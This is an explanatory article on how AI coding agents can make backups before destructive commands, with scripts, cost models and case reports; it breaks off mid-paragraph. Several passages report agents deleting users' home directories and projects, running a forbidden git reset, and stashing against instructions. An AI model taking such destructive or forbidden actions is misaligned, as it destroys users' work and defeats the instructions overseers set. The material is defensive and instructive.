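# How AI Agents Make Safety Copies Before Destructive Operations

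## What a safety copy is and when it is worth making

A safety copy is a copy of data that an AI agent, or the software around it, makes just before a destructive operation so that someone can undo the operation. Destructive operations delete, overwrite or reset data. Common examples are `rm -rf`, which removes a folder and everything under it, `DROP TABLE`, which removes a table from a database, and `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes in the version-control system git. System administrators were making copies before running such commands long before AI agents existed. Agents now run the same commands quickly, often without anyone reading each one, so developers have to decide when an agent should make a copy.

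Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or calling outside services. The model only writes tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this command in this folder". The agent software, the program around the model (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples), checks each request against its permissions, runs it and returns the output. The model then writes the next call. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface, and about 0.8% of them, roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which a safety copy cannot undo. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where deleting files and altering tables is routine.

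A dangerous command can look harmless. *The blast radius principle* (2026), an article on working with coding assistants, gives the example of an assistant that proposes three removal commands to tidy up a JavaScript project. The last command lists three project folders and then `~/`, which the shell expands to the user's home directory, including login keys, documents and every other project. Including `~/` widens the blast radius, which is everything that one mistaken action or one set of credentials can destroy, from the project to the user's account.

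OpenAI (2025) asks its models to plan for such mistakes. Its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave, lists precautions such as backing up state before irreversible steps, doing dry runs, and keeping a clear record of how to reverse each action. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the compliant reply offers to archive them.

### How a copy makes a deletion reversible

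Automated planning, the branch of computer science that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, has an exact account of undoing. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, treat a state *s* as the set of facts that hold in it. An action *a* has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes, so that running it gives

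a[s] = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

An action *a* is reversible over a set of states *S* if the same sequence of actions π can undo it for every state in *S* where *a* can run. For each such state *s*, π can run after *a* and restores *s*, so π[a[s]] = s.

A simple model of deletion tracks two facts, "original" (the file is in its place) and "copy" (an identical file exists elsewhere). Deleting requires "original" and removes it. Copying requires "original" and adds "copy". Restoring requires "copy" and adds "original". Deleting from the state {original} leads to the empty state, where neither copying nor restoring can run, so the deletion can't be undone. Deleting from {original, copy} leads to {copy}, and restoring then returns to {original, copy}. The delete command is the same in both cases, but the safety copy changes the state in which the agent runs it. If the copy is inside the deleted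 folder, deletion removes both facts and the file can't be restored.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns this definition into a gate for agents. Before a call that changes data, the gate searches a hand-written catalogue of the tools for a sequence that would reverse the call. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and refuses the call if the score is below 0.80. On simulated customer-service tasks, the gate raised the average task score in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain, and stronger agents often did worse with it. Refusing a call can leave the user's work undone. A safety copy supplies the missing reverse sequence, so the call can go ahead.

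Exact restoration takes more than a safety copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements: a full record of the prior state, the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A safety copy meets only the first. An agent that has permission to delete but not to write cannot restore the copy, and no copy can undo a message that people have already read. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes in the outside world, which may be impossible to reverse. Rolling back the conversation therefore removes a deletion from the transcript but does not bring back the file.

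### Five forms

| Form | What it captures | Typical cost | How to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copy | The named files and folders as they stand at that moment | Disk space equal to their size; time in proportion | Copy them back to the old path |
| Move to a holding directory | The items themselves, under a new path | Almost no time on the same disk, but no space comes free until someone empties the directory | Move them back |
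| Git stash or branch | Stash: uncommitted changes to tracked files, and other files only on request. Branch: whatever the agent commits to it | Usually little space and a moment's time | `git stash apply` or `git stash pop`; for a branch, check out the files from it |
| Database dump | One database or chosen tables, in a file from which to rebuild them | Time and disk space that grow with the data | Run a script dump through `psql` or an archive dump through `pg_restore` |
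| Volume snapshot | A whole disk or volume, including files that nobody thought of | Little at first with copy-on-write; a monthly storage fee in the cloud | Create a new volume from the snapshot, or copy single files out of it |

An agent can move files to a holding directory instead of deleting them. This is not strictly copying, since only one set of the data exists. It takes few resources, but it defeats the purpose if the user wanted to free disk space. *The blast radius principle* also advises checking the destination for name collisions.

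A database dump has to capture a single moment, even while other people are using the database. According to *pg_dump*, the manual page for the export tool of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the tool makes a consistent export without blocking readers or writers, but is not recommended for regular backups of production databases except in simple cases. A single dump before a risky change is a smaller job than regular backups, but on a large database it can still take longer than an impatient user will wait.

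Snapshots of large disks can be quick because of copy-on-write. A disk holds its data in small blocks, and the file system keeps a map of which blocks belong to which file. To take a snapshot, the system saves the map and leaves the blocks where they are, so the size of the disk has little effect on how long it takes. When a program later changes a block, the system writes the new contents to a free block and updates the live map to point there, while the snapshot's map still points to the old block. Some systems instead copy the old block elsewhere and then overwrite the original, which preserves the old data just as well. Deleting a file removes it from the live map only. If an agent changes 2 GB of a 100 GB disk, the snapshot takes up about 2 GB, while a full copy would take up 100 GB.

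The snapshot shares every unchanged block with the original, so if the disk fails, both are lost. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores snapshots of its EBS disk volumes in a separate storage service. AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* explains that the first snapshot of a volume therefore has to be full, while later ones add only new and changed blocks. The size depends on how much data the volume holds, not on its nominal capacity. According to AWS's *Modify Amazon EBS snapshots*, customers pay by the gigabyte-month, and each snapshot can be used to restore all of its data to a new volume.

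### Five conditions for a copy that works

A safety copy works if it is complete, was made before the destructive operation, and is stored where that operation can't affect it, and if someone can find it and has shown that it restores.

Incomplete copies are easy to make because each tool's defaults leave something out. Git stashes ignored files only with the option `--all`, and ignored files are often the ones that hold passwords and local settings. A PostgreSQL dump of a single table may not restore by itself into a clean database, because the table may depend on objects that the dump omits. Waghmare and Sufi found a less obvious gap when they made a git commit during an unfinished merge and then ran the documented undo. The undo restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but not the markers that record the pending merge.

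The timing of a safety copy matters most when a tool makes its changes final at once. Waghmare and Sufi tested one such tool on SQLite, a small database system. The tool committed every update before it returned, so a `ROLLBACK` command sent afterwards had no open transaction to cancel. When they had saved the old values beforehand, a reverse update restored them. Their scheme counts a call as restorable only after the software has confirmed that the earlier state was saved. In the file tests where saving it was not possible, the software treated the call as irreversible and withheld the edit every time.

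A safety copy is worthless if it is inside the folder that the agent deletes, or if a single operation using the same credentials erases both the copy and the original. The software company PocketOS lost its snapshots along with the original in the second way.

A safety copy can also be hard to find. The person who needs it may look for it weeks later, after the session that made it has closed and the system has emptied its temporary folders. `git stash list` shows what git has set aside, but a copied folder has no equivalent record unless the agent reports the path, the time and the command that restores it.

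A plausible file size is weak evidence that a dump will restore correctly. PostgreSQL's *SQL Dump* notes that the restore program continues after an error by default, which leaves a partly restored database. An option runs the whole restore as one transaction, so it either completes or changes nothing. The reliable way to test a dump is to restore it to a scratch location and compare the result with the original.

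Restoring even a perfect copy can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi let a second writer edit a file after the agent had changed it, then restored the whole old file. This erased the second writer's edit in all eight trials. A three-way merge, which compares the old version, the agent's version and the current one, kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a human to resolve. They saw the same problem in SQLite, where undoing the creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compares the result with the old state would have passed.

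### Who makes the copy

The agent can make the copy itself by running `cp` or `pg_dump` before the destructive operation. This needs no new software, and the agent has the context to judge what is worth keeping. But if the agent misjudges the operation, it may also misjudge what to copy or whether to make a copy at all.

The agent software can make the copy itself, whether or not the model detects a danger. The runtime in *Planarian* (2026), for example, takes snapshots with an overhead of 3%. Such software protects only what it can reach, so a snapshot of the local workspace cannot restore a database on another server.

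The storage platform can keep copies out of the agent's reach, but it may not do so by default. According to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshots*, AWS does not back up EBS volumes automatically, so the customer has to. If the customer sets a retention rule for deleted snapshots, any snapshot the rule covers goes to a Recycle Bin when someone deletes it, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot*. This gives some protection against an agent that deletes a volume and then its snapshots, as long as the agent's credentials do not give it access to the bin. The platform has no information about the agent's task, so it cannot distinguish a worthless test volume from the only copy of the customer records.

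### The cost rule

How much it takes to undo an action matters, as well as whether it can be undone. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, call an action *k*-bounded reversible if some way of undoing it costs at most *k*. In their example of a shopping agent, undoing "add to cart" costs 1 unit. Undoing an order that has already shipped costs at least 12: 10 for the return, 1 for a new search and 1 to put the item back in the cart. That last step can fail any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. They suggest that an agent may act alone when the worst-case cost is certain to be small, and should otherwise consider asking a human.

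With safety copies, the agent pays for the copy every time and gets the benefit only after an accident. Let *p* be the chance that the act destroys something wanted, *L* the loss if it does, and *q* the chance that the copy survives and restores. Let *c* be the cost in disk and time, and *e* the expected harm from exposure of the copy, for instance if it contains passwords and somebody else reads it. Without a copy the expected loss is p × L. With one it is p × (1 − q) × L, plus c + e. The copy is therefore worth making when

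p × q × L > c + e.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* = 0.001, *L* = $50,000 and *q* = 0.9. The copy is then worth $45. If half of the accidents also destroy the copy, *q* falls to 0.45 and the value falls to $22.50. If disk and time cost $1 and the exposure risk is negligible, the copy is worth making in both cases. But if the data are customer records and *e* is $30, the total cost rises to $31, and the copy is worth making only if it is stored where those accidents can't destroy it. For a build folder that the agent can regenerate for $5, the same calculation justifies spending less than half a cent on a copy.

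The exact value of *p* hardly matters when the data is valuable. At q = 0.9 and a total cost of $1, the copy breaks even at one accident in 45,000 operations. Anthropic's 0.8% is not an estimate of *p*, because it includes all actions that appeared irreversible, whether or not they were mistakes.

*q* is harder to estimate because it is not independent of *p*. Many accidents begin with a wrong belief about the target, and the same belief can lead the agent to copy the wrong files or none at all. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an account by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux of cases in which GPT-5.6 tried to redefine the home directory variable as a temporary folder and then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. An agent that believes the target is a temporary folder has no reason to copy it first.

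An agent can make a safety copy and still lose the original if the copy and the deletion interpret the same file path differently. *The blast radius principle* describes a folder `trusted` that contains a link, `escape`, to a folder elsewhere. A program that treats the path `trusted/escape/../victim` as text shortens it to `trusted/victim`, but the file system follows the link and reaches a different file called `victim`. If the agent used the shortened path to copy and the original path to delete, it would save one file and delete the other. The copy would open normally but contain the wrong data.

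The *q* in the rule is therefore the chance of a good copy *given that the agent was wrong*. A backup routine that succeeds on 99 ordinary days out of 100 may fail far more often when the agent has made a mistake. One remedy is to use a backup system that doesn't rely on the agent to identify the target, such as a platform that snapshots the whole volume.

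## Copying or moving files first: agents whose own backups lost the data

An agent that copies or moves files to protect them from a destructive operation can lose them if it gets the source or destination wrong. Between July 2025 and September 2026, users reported such losses with Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Most of the evidence is the users' own posts, some with partial logs, so what the agent did is often clearer than why it did it.

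### A backup inside its own source

In October 2025, RonaSkull, a Cursor forum user, posted a bug report titled *AI assistant deleted entire directory via recursive backup loop*. The agent had run a Python script on Windows 10 to back up a working folder. The script stopped with Windows error 206, "The file name or extension is too long", and the folder was gone. RonaSkull estimated that the lost work was worth about $100,000.

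The script called `shutil.copytree(source_path, backup_path)`, Python's function for copying a folder and everything under it. The destination was `backups/backup_` followed by the time in seconds. In the logs, the path `backups\backup_1760998297\backups\backup_1760998297` went on repeating itself. This happens when the folder `backups` is inside the folder that the script copies:

1. `copytree` lists the contents of the source, which include a `backups` folder from an earlier run.
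2. It creates `backup_1760998297` inside `backups` and starts to fill it.
3. When it reaches `backups`, it finds the new, half-filled backup there and copies that as well, one level further down.
4. The new level contains another `backups` folder, so step 3 repeats until something fails.

Each round adds 26 characters to the path, so it reaches the traditional Windows limit of 260 in fewer than ten rounds. The same script can pass a first test because, if no `backups` folder exists yet, `copytree` makes its list before creating one. That first copy finishes normally, but the second run loops.

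The post gives a different cause, a backup routine that kept calling itself and made a folder with a new number each time. But the number in the logs never changes, and it corresponds to a single second on the evening of 20 October 2025. This fits one call to `copytree` better than several.

The post also says the path error deleted the source folder, but this kind of error cannot do that because `copytree` only reads the source. When it fails to create a file, it records the failure, continues with the rest and raises an exception at the end, leaving the source intact beside a partial copy. Another command must have deleted the source, and the post doesn't show it. The script may have treated the backup as a move, ignored the exception and deleted the "old" folder. Or someone may have tried to delete the runaway folders, whose long paths make them awkward to remove on Windows, and targeted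 the parent folder by mistake. Only the commands that ran after the error could show what deleted it.

The model wrote the explanation in the post after the loss, when the user asked it how to reproduce the bug. It ended by admitting that everything was its fault. A Cursor staff member replied that such an admission is only the model trying to sound helpful, and advised keeping at least three backups and trying scripts in a test folder first. RonaSkull answered that the issue was Cursor's safeguards, because the assistant had run the file operations itself without explicit confirmation.

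Checking whether the destination was inside the source would have prevented the loop. The standard Linux `cp` command makes this check and reports that it cannot copy a directory into itself, but Python's `copytree` does not check.

### A misplaced backup and its removal

On 7 August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* covered a post by the user Ecstatic-Big5126 on r/ClaudeCode, a Reddit forum. The user had asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. The model put it in the wrong directory and then, to correct this, ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`. The path was the user's whole profile folder, and the model afterwards wrote, "Sorry, typo."

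The user reported losing an entire drive. Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!*, concluded from the screenshots that the damage was limited to the user's profile. Windows and the installed programs survived, so the computer could still start. But the profile, the Windows equivalent of a home directory, held the user's own files.

Both outlets blame the way the path was written. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `C:\Users\harih` becomes `/c/Users/harih/`, and they suggest that the model mistook the unfamiliar form for a temporary folder. This is an inference from the command. The word "typo" would also fit a simpler mistake, in which the model meant to delete a subfolder of the profile but left off the end of the path.

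Under either explanation, the backup step itself did no harm. A backup in the wrong place takes up some disk space, but the agent could have left it there and told the user where it was. The cleanup was the destructive operation, and the agent ran it without a safety copy. If the misplaced backup was somewhere in the profile, the same command deleted that too. An agent that must remove a bad copy can at least save the destination path in a variable when it makes the copy, then delete exactly that path instead of writing it out again.

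### A copy with links back to the original

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (25 September 2026) covers a different loss that also involved Claude Code on Windows. In a since-deleted post on another Reddit forum, a developer reported that the agent had removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

This loss also involved a safety copy. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-option data and had told Claude Code to test its fixes on a "mirror" of the files to keep the originals untouched. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well, and the last was to rebuild the mirror.

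*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent then wrote its own script to delete the old mirror, because the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files there, but left the junctions themselves in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The figures come from the developer, and nobody has confirmed them independently.

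So the mirror was only partly a copy. Each junction provided a second path to the same files, so deleting them through either path deleted the only set. Counting the files in the mirror would not have revealed this, because a program that follows links counts the same files under both paths.

Git could not repair the damage because the script had reached the project's `.git` folder, where git keeps its history. InternetUA reports that the index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The developer had no current copy on a remote server.

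On Windows, `dir /AL /S` lists the links under a folder, and a plain `rmdir` on a junction removes the link without touching its target. An agent that ran the first command on the mirror would have found 614 links and had reason to stop.

### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the Gemini CLI incident to 21 July 2025. It links to the bug report that the user, product manager Anuraag Gupta, filed on GitHub with a log of the session. Gupta also published a longer account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Programmers discussed it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces.

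Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was running in and move the existing files to a new folder, `anuraag_xyz project`. The agent could not rename its own working folder. It ran `mkdir` to create the new folder next to the old one, then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), `mkdir` had failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.

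The Windows command `move` and its Unix counterpart `mv` do two different jobs. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it and keeps its name. If nothing exists at the destination, the file takes the destination as its new name. Whether the agent's command files something away or renames it therefore depends on whether an earlier `mkdir` worked. On Linux, with two files `a` and `b` and no folder called `dest`, the results are:

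| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `mv a dest` | `a` is now a file called `dest`; the command reports success |
| `mv b dest`, run next | `b` takes the name `dest` and the contents of `a` are lost; the command reports success |
| `mv a b dest`, run instead of the other two | An error, and both files stay where they are |

According to Gupta, each file took the name `anuraag_xyz project` and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left. A series of single moves would behave that way, but the agent ran one command with a wildcard. A commenter in the frontpage thread wrote that Windows stops in that situation with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and the session's output showed no such file. Gupta had disclosed that AI helped write the technical analysis and that he knew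 almost nothing about the Windows tool.

Overwriting is therefore a doubtful explanation for this incident, although it is a real risk for any script that moves files one at a time. Windows normally prompts before overwriting a file, but not when the command comes from a batch file, and an agent's commands often run with nobody there to answer a prompt.

Gupta then asked the agent to reverse the moves. It replied that it could not search outside the project directory, which was now empty, even though its `move` command had pointed outside that directory. An agent cannot check or restore safety copies in a location it cannot read, so the agent software has to allow both reading and writing wherever the copies go.

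Two habits prevent this kind of failure. The agent can make the move conditional on the folder, and it can use an option that rules out renaming:

`mkdir -- "$dest" && mv -n -t "$dest" -- *`

The `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeded. With `-t`, `mv` treats the destination as a folder and fails if that folder doesn't exist, and `-n` stops it from overwriting existing files. Using `--backup=numbered` instead of `-n` keeps the older file under a new name.

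### A procedure that deletes last

The following Linux script copies a folder, checks the copy and then deletes the original. Its two arguments are the folder and an existing storage location.

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
set -euo pipefail
src=$(realpath -e -- "$1")
store=$(realpath -e -- "$2")

# Stop if the storage location is inside the source
case "$store/" in "$src"/*) exit 1 ;; esac

# Stop if the copy would not fit
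need=$(du -sb -- "$src" | cut -f1)
free=$(df -B1 --output=avail -- "$store" | tail -n 1)
(( free > need ))

# Copy into a new folder with a unique name
dst=$(mktemp -d -- "$store/$(basename -- "$src").XXXXXX")
cp -a -- "$src/." "$dst/"

# Compare the number of items, then the contents
count()  { find "$1" -printf . | wc -c; }
hashes() { (cd -- "$1" && find . -type f -print0 | sort -z | xargs -0r sha256sum); }
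[ "$(count "$src")" -eq "$(count "$dst")" ]
hashes "$src" > "$dst.sha256"
hashes "$dst" | cmp - "$dst.sha256"

printf 'Copied %s to %s\n' "$src" "$dst"
rm -r --one-file-system -- "$src"
```

The second line makes the script stop at the first command that fails, so `rm` runs only if everything before it succeeded. `realpath -e` follows any links in the path to find the folder's true location, and fails if the folder does not exist. The script uses that location for both the copy and the deletion, so if the agent has chosen the wrong folder, the copy contains the folder the user will need to restore. If the agent has chosen the user's home directory, as GPT-5.6 did by mistake, and the storage location is inside it, the script stops before copying anything.

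The comparison uses SHA-256 hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash. The count includes folders and links as well as files, so it also reveals a missing empty folder, which the hashes would not.

`cp -a` copies a link as a link and leaves out whatever it points to. `rm -r` removes the link and leaves its target alone, so the copy covers what the deletion removes. The script that Claude Code wrote for the mirror went wrong because it followed links while deleting. On Windows, `robocopy` with the options `/E /XJ` copies a tree and skips junctions. An exit code below 8 means that no copy failed. A successful copy usually returns 1, which an agent may misread as an error.

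If another program saves a file between the script's last comparison and the deletion, the copy won't have the new version, and `rm` will destroy it. Stopping the programs that write to the folder prevents this. The copy also contains any passwords that were in the source, so its storage location needs permissions at least as strict as the source's.

### What a full copy costs

*Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware, 28 August 2026) describes a loss by the developer Sebastien Guillemot. He wanted a script that would give each agent its own folder under `/tmp` and clear it afterwards. Claude Fable wrote the script and began reviewing it. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran a test of the deletion safeguards. The test deleted Guillemot's entire 700 GB data folder, including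 a week's work.

At 500 MB per second, copying 700 GB takes about 23 minutes and needs another 700 GB of free space. Checking the hashes means reading both the original and the copy in full. Reading them one after the other at the same speed adds about 47 minutes, for a total of 70. These figures are optimistic, because a disk that reads the original and writes the copy at the same time has to share its speed between the two, and a folder of many small files copies more slowly than a few large ones.

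Few users would wait 70 minutes for a copy before a routine cleanup, and a disk that needs cleaning up is often too full to hold one. For Guillemot's task, a quicker precaution would have been to test the deletion script on a few dummy files in a scratch folder, using an account or container with no access to the real data.

### Moving files to a holding directory

Moving a file within one disk avoids the wait for a copy, because the file system changes only the entry that records the file's name and folder. The contents stay in the same blocks, so the move frees no space.

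To move data between two disks, `mv` has to copy it to the second disk and then delete it from the first. Moving the 700 GB therefore takes at least 23 minutes again, but it does free the space on the first disk. The standard Linux `mv` deletes a folder only after it has copied all of it, so an interruption leaves the original complete and an unfinished copy at the destination. The command looks the same whether the move is within one disk or between two, but an agent can check beforehand with `stat -c %d`, which prints a number for the file system that holds each path. If the numbers for the source and the holding directory match, the move will normally be instant.

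Files from different directories can overwrite each other when an agent moves them into the same holding directory. Suppose an agent clears out two old services and moves `billing/config.json` and then `search/config.json` to `/holding`. Both become `/holding/config.json`, so the backup step itself destroys the billing file, and `mv` gives no error. The agent can prevent this by creating a new subfolder for each operation and keeping the original folder structure inside it, which also records where each file belongs.

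Desktop systems have a holding directory for deleted files, called the trash or Recycle Bin. File Explorer on Windows moves deleted files there, but `rm` does not, as Rocky explains, and its `-f` option also suppresses any request for confirmation. Agents mostly work through the command line, so they bypass the protection users are accustomed to. On many Linux desktops, an agent can instead use `gio trash`, which moves a file to the trash and records its old path. Rocky recommends a rule that the agent never deletes files and only moves them to a trash folder in the project.

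A rule of this kind depends on the model following it every time. AcaClaw's *Data Safety* describes an add-on that enforces it in software. The add-on extends OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and is designed for academic research data. It intercepts each tool call before it runs. When the agent issues `rm data/old-results.csv`, the add-on instead moves the file to a dated folder outside the workspace and puts the time in front of the file name, as in `14-30-22.old-results.csv`. A small file beside it records the original path, the size, the hash and the session that deleted it, and one command restores the deleted item.

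The developers chose their own trash folder over the system's because the system trash is in a different place on each platform, is often missing on servers without a desktop, and may be inaccessible from inside a sandbox. By default, the tool keeps items for 30 days and stores at most 5 GB, removing the oldest first. Guillemot's folder was 140 times the size limit, so the defaults suit documents and scripts better than large datasets.

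The tool also copies an existing file before the agent edits it, then compares the hashes of the original and the copy. If the hashes differ or the disk is full, it blocks the edit. By default, it skips some paths, including `.git/`, so the git history needs a separate backup.

This design would not have stopped every loss described above. AcaClaw's list of the deletions it rewrites covers the agent's own delete tool and `rm` and `rmdir` in shell commands. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent wrote a script and ran it. The command contained only the script's name, so a filter that checks commands would miss the deletions inside the script. The timestamps in the file names are also precise only to the second, so two files called `config.json` deleted in the same second would collide unless the tool adds something else to the name.

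### Recoveries

In the autumn of 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and the entire current syllabus. The files were recovered, but Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* credits Dropbox with the recovery, not a copy made by Claude. Dropbox syncs a folder to its own servers and keeps deleted files for a time. It was already doing this before Claude started work, so the backup did not depend on Claude recognising the risk.

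It is hard to find a well-documented case in which an agent's own file copy saved the data. The closest example is an anecdote from the Hacker News thread on frontpage. A programmer asked Claude to remove an unused function, and it deleted the whole file, `src/main.rs`, instead. Claude then wrote that it had made a mistake and restored the file with `jj undo`, a command in the version-control system Jujutsu. The programmer thought this was the wrong command, but it worked because the prompt included an instruction to commit after every terminal command, so the latest commit recorded little except the deletion.

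The shortage of such cases is weak evidence against safety copies, because a deletion that someone quickly reverses rarely makes the news. In Waghmare and Sufi's laboratory tests, saved copies restored the earlier state.

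## Stashing and branching in git: a notes folder lost by a Cursor agent

Johan, a Cursor user running a build from July 2026, lost a folder of personal notes that git could not restore. Johan described the loss in a forum post, *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*. The "vault" is a folder of notes for the program Obsidian. A folder under git can look safe to delete because git keeps old versions of a project.

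Johan had asked the agent to rename two GitHub repositories and build a zip file of a starter version of the vault. The agent ran a packaging script it had written in an earlier session. By default, the script put its output in `../Light Life`, the vault Johan worked in every day. Before copying the starter files there, the script ran `fs.rmSync(outDir, { recursive: true, force: true })`, the Node.js equivalent of `rm -rf`. The command deleted the daily notes, projects, tasks and inbox, along with the `.git` folder.

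The agent then tried to repair the damage. It renamed the overwritten folder `Light-Life-packaged-starter-backup`, though the folder held only the starter files that had replaced Johan's notes, and cloned his private repository from GitHub under the old name. The clone succeeded and looked like the vault, but the repository had only one commit, with the initial folder structure and settings. Johan had deliberately excluded the personal folders using `.gitignore`, a list of paths for git to leave out, so the notes had never been on GitHub.

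Renaming the folder did no damage, but cloning wrote new files, which may have overwritten the deleted ones. A deleted file's contents can stay on the disk until something writes over them. A Cursor staff member advised Johan to stop writing to the disk, try file-recovery tools and check Google Drive for older versions. The same person explained that Cursor's delete checks, like AcaClaw's, miss deletions inside a script.

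A git safety copy made before the script ran would have saved the notes only if it had included ignored files and been stored outside the vault. By default, git's usual commands leave out ignored files and don't store the copy outside the vault.

### What each git command captures

Git sorts a project's files into three groups. Tracked files are those Git already records, untracked files are those it detects but does not yet record, and ignored files are those it skips because they match a rule in `.gitignore`. The index, or staging area, lists what will go into the next commit. `HEAD` is the commit that the current work builds on.

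| Command | Captures | Misses | Effect on the working files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git stash push` | Changes to tracked files | Untracked and ignored files | Returns tracked files to `HEAD` |
| `git stash push -u` | Untracked files as well | Ignored files | Also removes untracked files |
| `git stash push --all` | Ignored files as well | Anything outside the project folder | Also removes ignored files, such as local settings and installed packages |
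| `git branch backup/x` | All commits up to `HEAD` | Every uncommitted change | None |
| `git switch -c backup/x`, then `git add --all` and `git commit` | Tracked and untracked files | Ignored files | None until the agent switches back to the old branch |
| `git worktree add -b agent/x ../project-x` | Committed files, in a second folder | Every uncommitted change | None |
| Commit from a temporary index | Tracked and untracked files, and ignored ones with `--force` | Anything outside the project folder | None |

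Running `git branch backup` on its own is the easiest to misjudge. The command succeeds immediately, but the new branch is only a name for an existing commit. If the user has been editing all morning without committing, the branch contains none of that work.

An agent can see what a copy would leave out by running `git status --short --ignored`, which marks ignored paths with `!!`. In Johan's vault, this would have listed the folders of notes.

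### Stashing clears the working files

A stash is a commit that git keeps off the normal branches. After saving it, `git stash push` resets the working files to `HEAD`. The command is meant for people who temporarily want a clean folder, so an agent that uses it as a backup also removes the user's unfinished work from the folder.

A stash can confuse the agent as well as the user. On 28 March 2026, a plain `git stash` ran during a long Cursor session and set aside changes to 45 files. The user, Dmitry Razumovskiy, had not asked for it, and the agent was only reading code at the time. The agent continued working with the old versions of the files and did not detect that hours of its own edits were missing. In the forum thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a staff member attributed the stash to an apparent bug in an internal operation. Cursor's checkpoints do not use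 git.

Razumovskiy found the stash in time to recover the work. When Cursor's staff later asked for details of the stash, it was no longer in the list, but `git fsck --dangling` still found the commit, because git does not erase a commit when the last reference to it is removed. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes the same behaviour in an attempt to hide the solutions to coding tasks from an agent. Deleting the branches was not enough, because `git show` could still read the commits by their hashes, so the researchers also ran `git gc --prune=now` to remove the data. Without that option, git's cleanup normally keeps unreferenced data for two weeks.

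An agent can also make a stash without clearing anything:

```bash
id=$(git stash create "before cleanup")
git stash store -m "before cleanup" "$id"
```

The first command builds the commit and the second adds it to the stash list. The commit covers only tracked files, and if none of them has changed, `create` prints nothing and `store` fails.

### Conflicts on restoring, and a hard reset

Restoring a stash merges it into the current files, which may have changed since the stash was made. In a Hacker News thread from March 2026, the user jeswin described this going wrong with Claude Code. The agent stashed the changes, although its instructions forbade it. It then ran `sed`, a search-and-replace tool, across the project and altered far too many files. Restoring the stash caused many conflicts, and nothing would run. The agent decided it couldn't fix the problem and ran `git reset --hard`.

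That reset did not necessarily destroy the stash. According to Git's manual, `git stash pop` normally removes an entry from the list after applying it, but keeps the entry if there is a conflict. The stashed work would then survive a hard reset, unless the agent also ran `git stash drop`. The reset does destroy any uncommitted changes made to tracked files after the stash, including the user's own edits. According to the `git reset` documentation, it also deletes untracked files that are in the way of tracked ones. OpenAI evaluates whether its models preserve such user work.

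It would have been safer for the agent to commit the `sed` changes to a branch and run `git stash branch recovered`. The second command creates the `recovered` branch at the commit where the stash was made and applies the stash there, so the stash can't conflict with later edits. The agent could then have compared the two branches file by file.

Stashing first does not make a reset acceptable either. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of how coding agents follow instructions, gave eight models a system prompt that forbade `git reset --hard` and a user request for that command. Six models never ran it. ChatGLM-4.6 ran it every time and Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 75% of cases. In one example, Doubao ran `git stash` and `git status`, then the forbidden reset, and recommended `git clean -fd` afterwards. The stash protected uncommitted changes to tracked files, but a plain stash omits untracked files, and `git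 clean -fd` would have deleted those if the user had followed the advice.

### A reset blamed on the wrong program

The Hacker News thread began with a different accusation. On 29 March 2026, mthwsjc_ (2026) reported in *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* that Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes. The next day, Bob (2026) repeated this as fact in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*. The evidence looked thorough because the reflog, git's record of where `HEAD` has pointed, had more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals, and Claude Code seemed to be the only program touching the repository.

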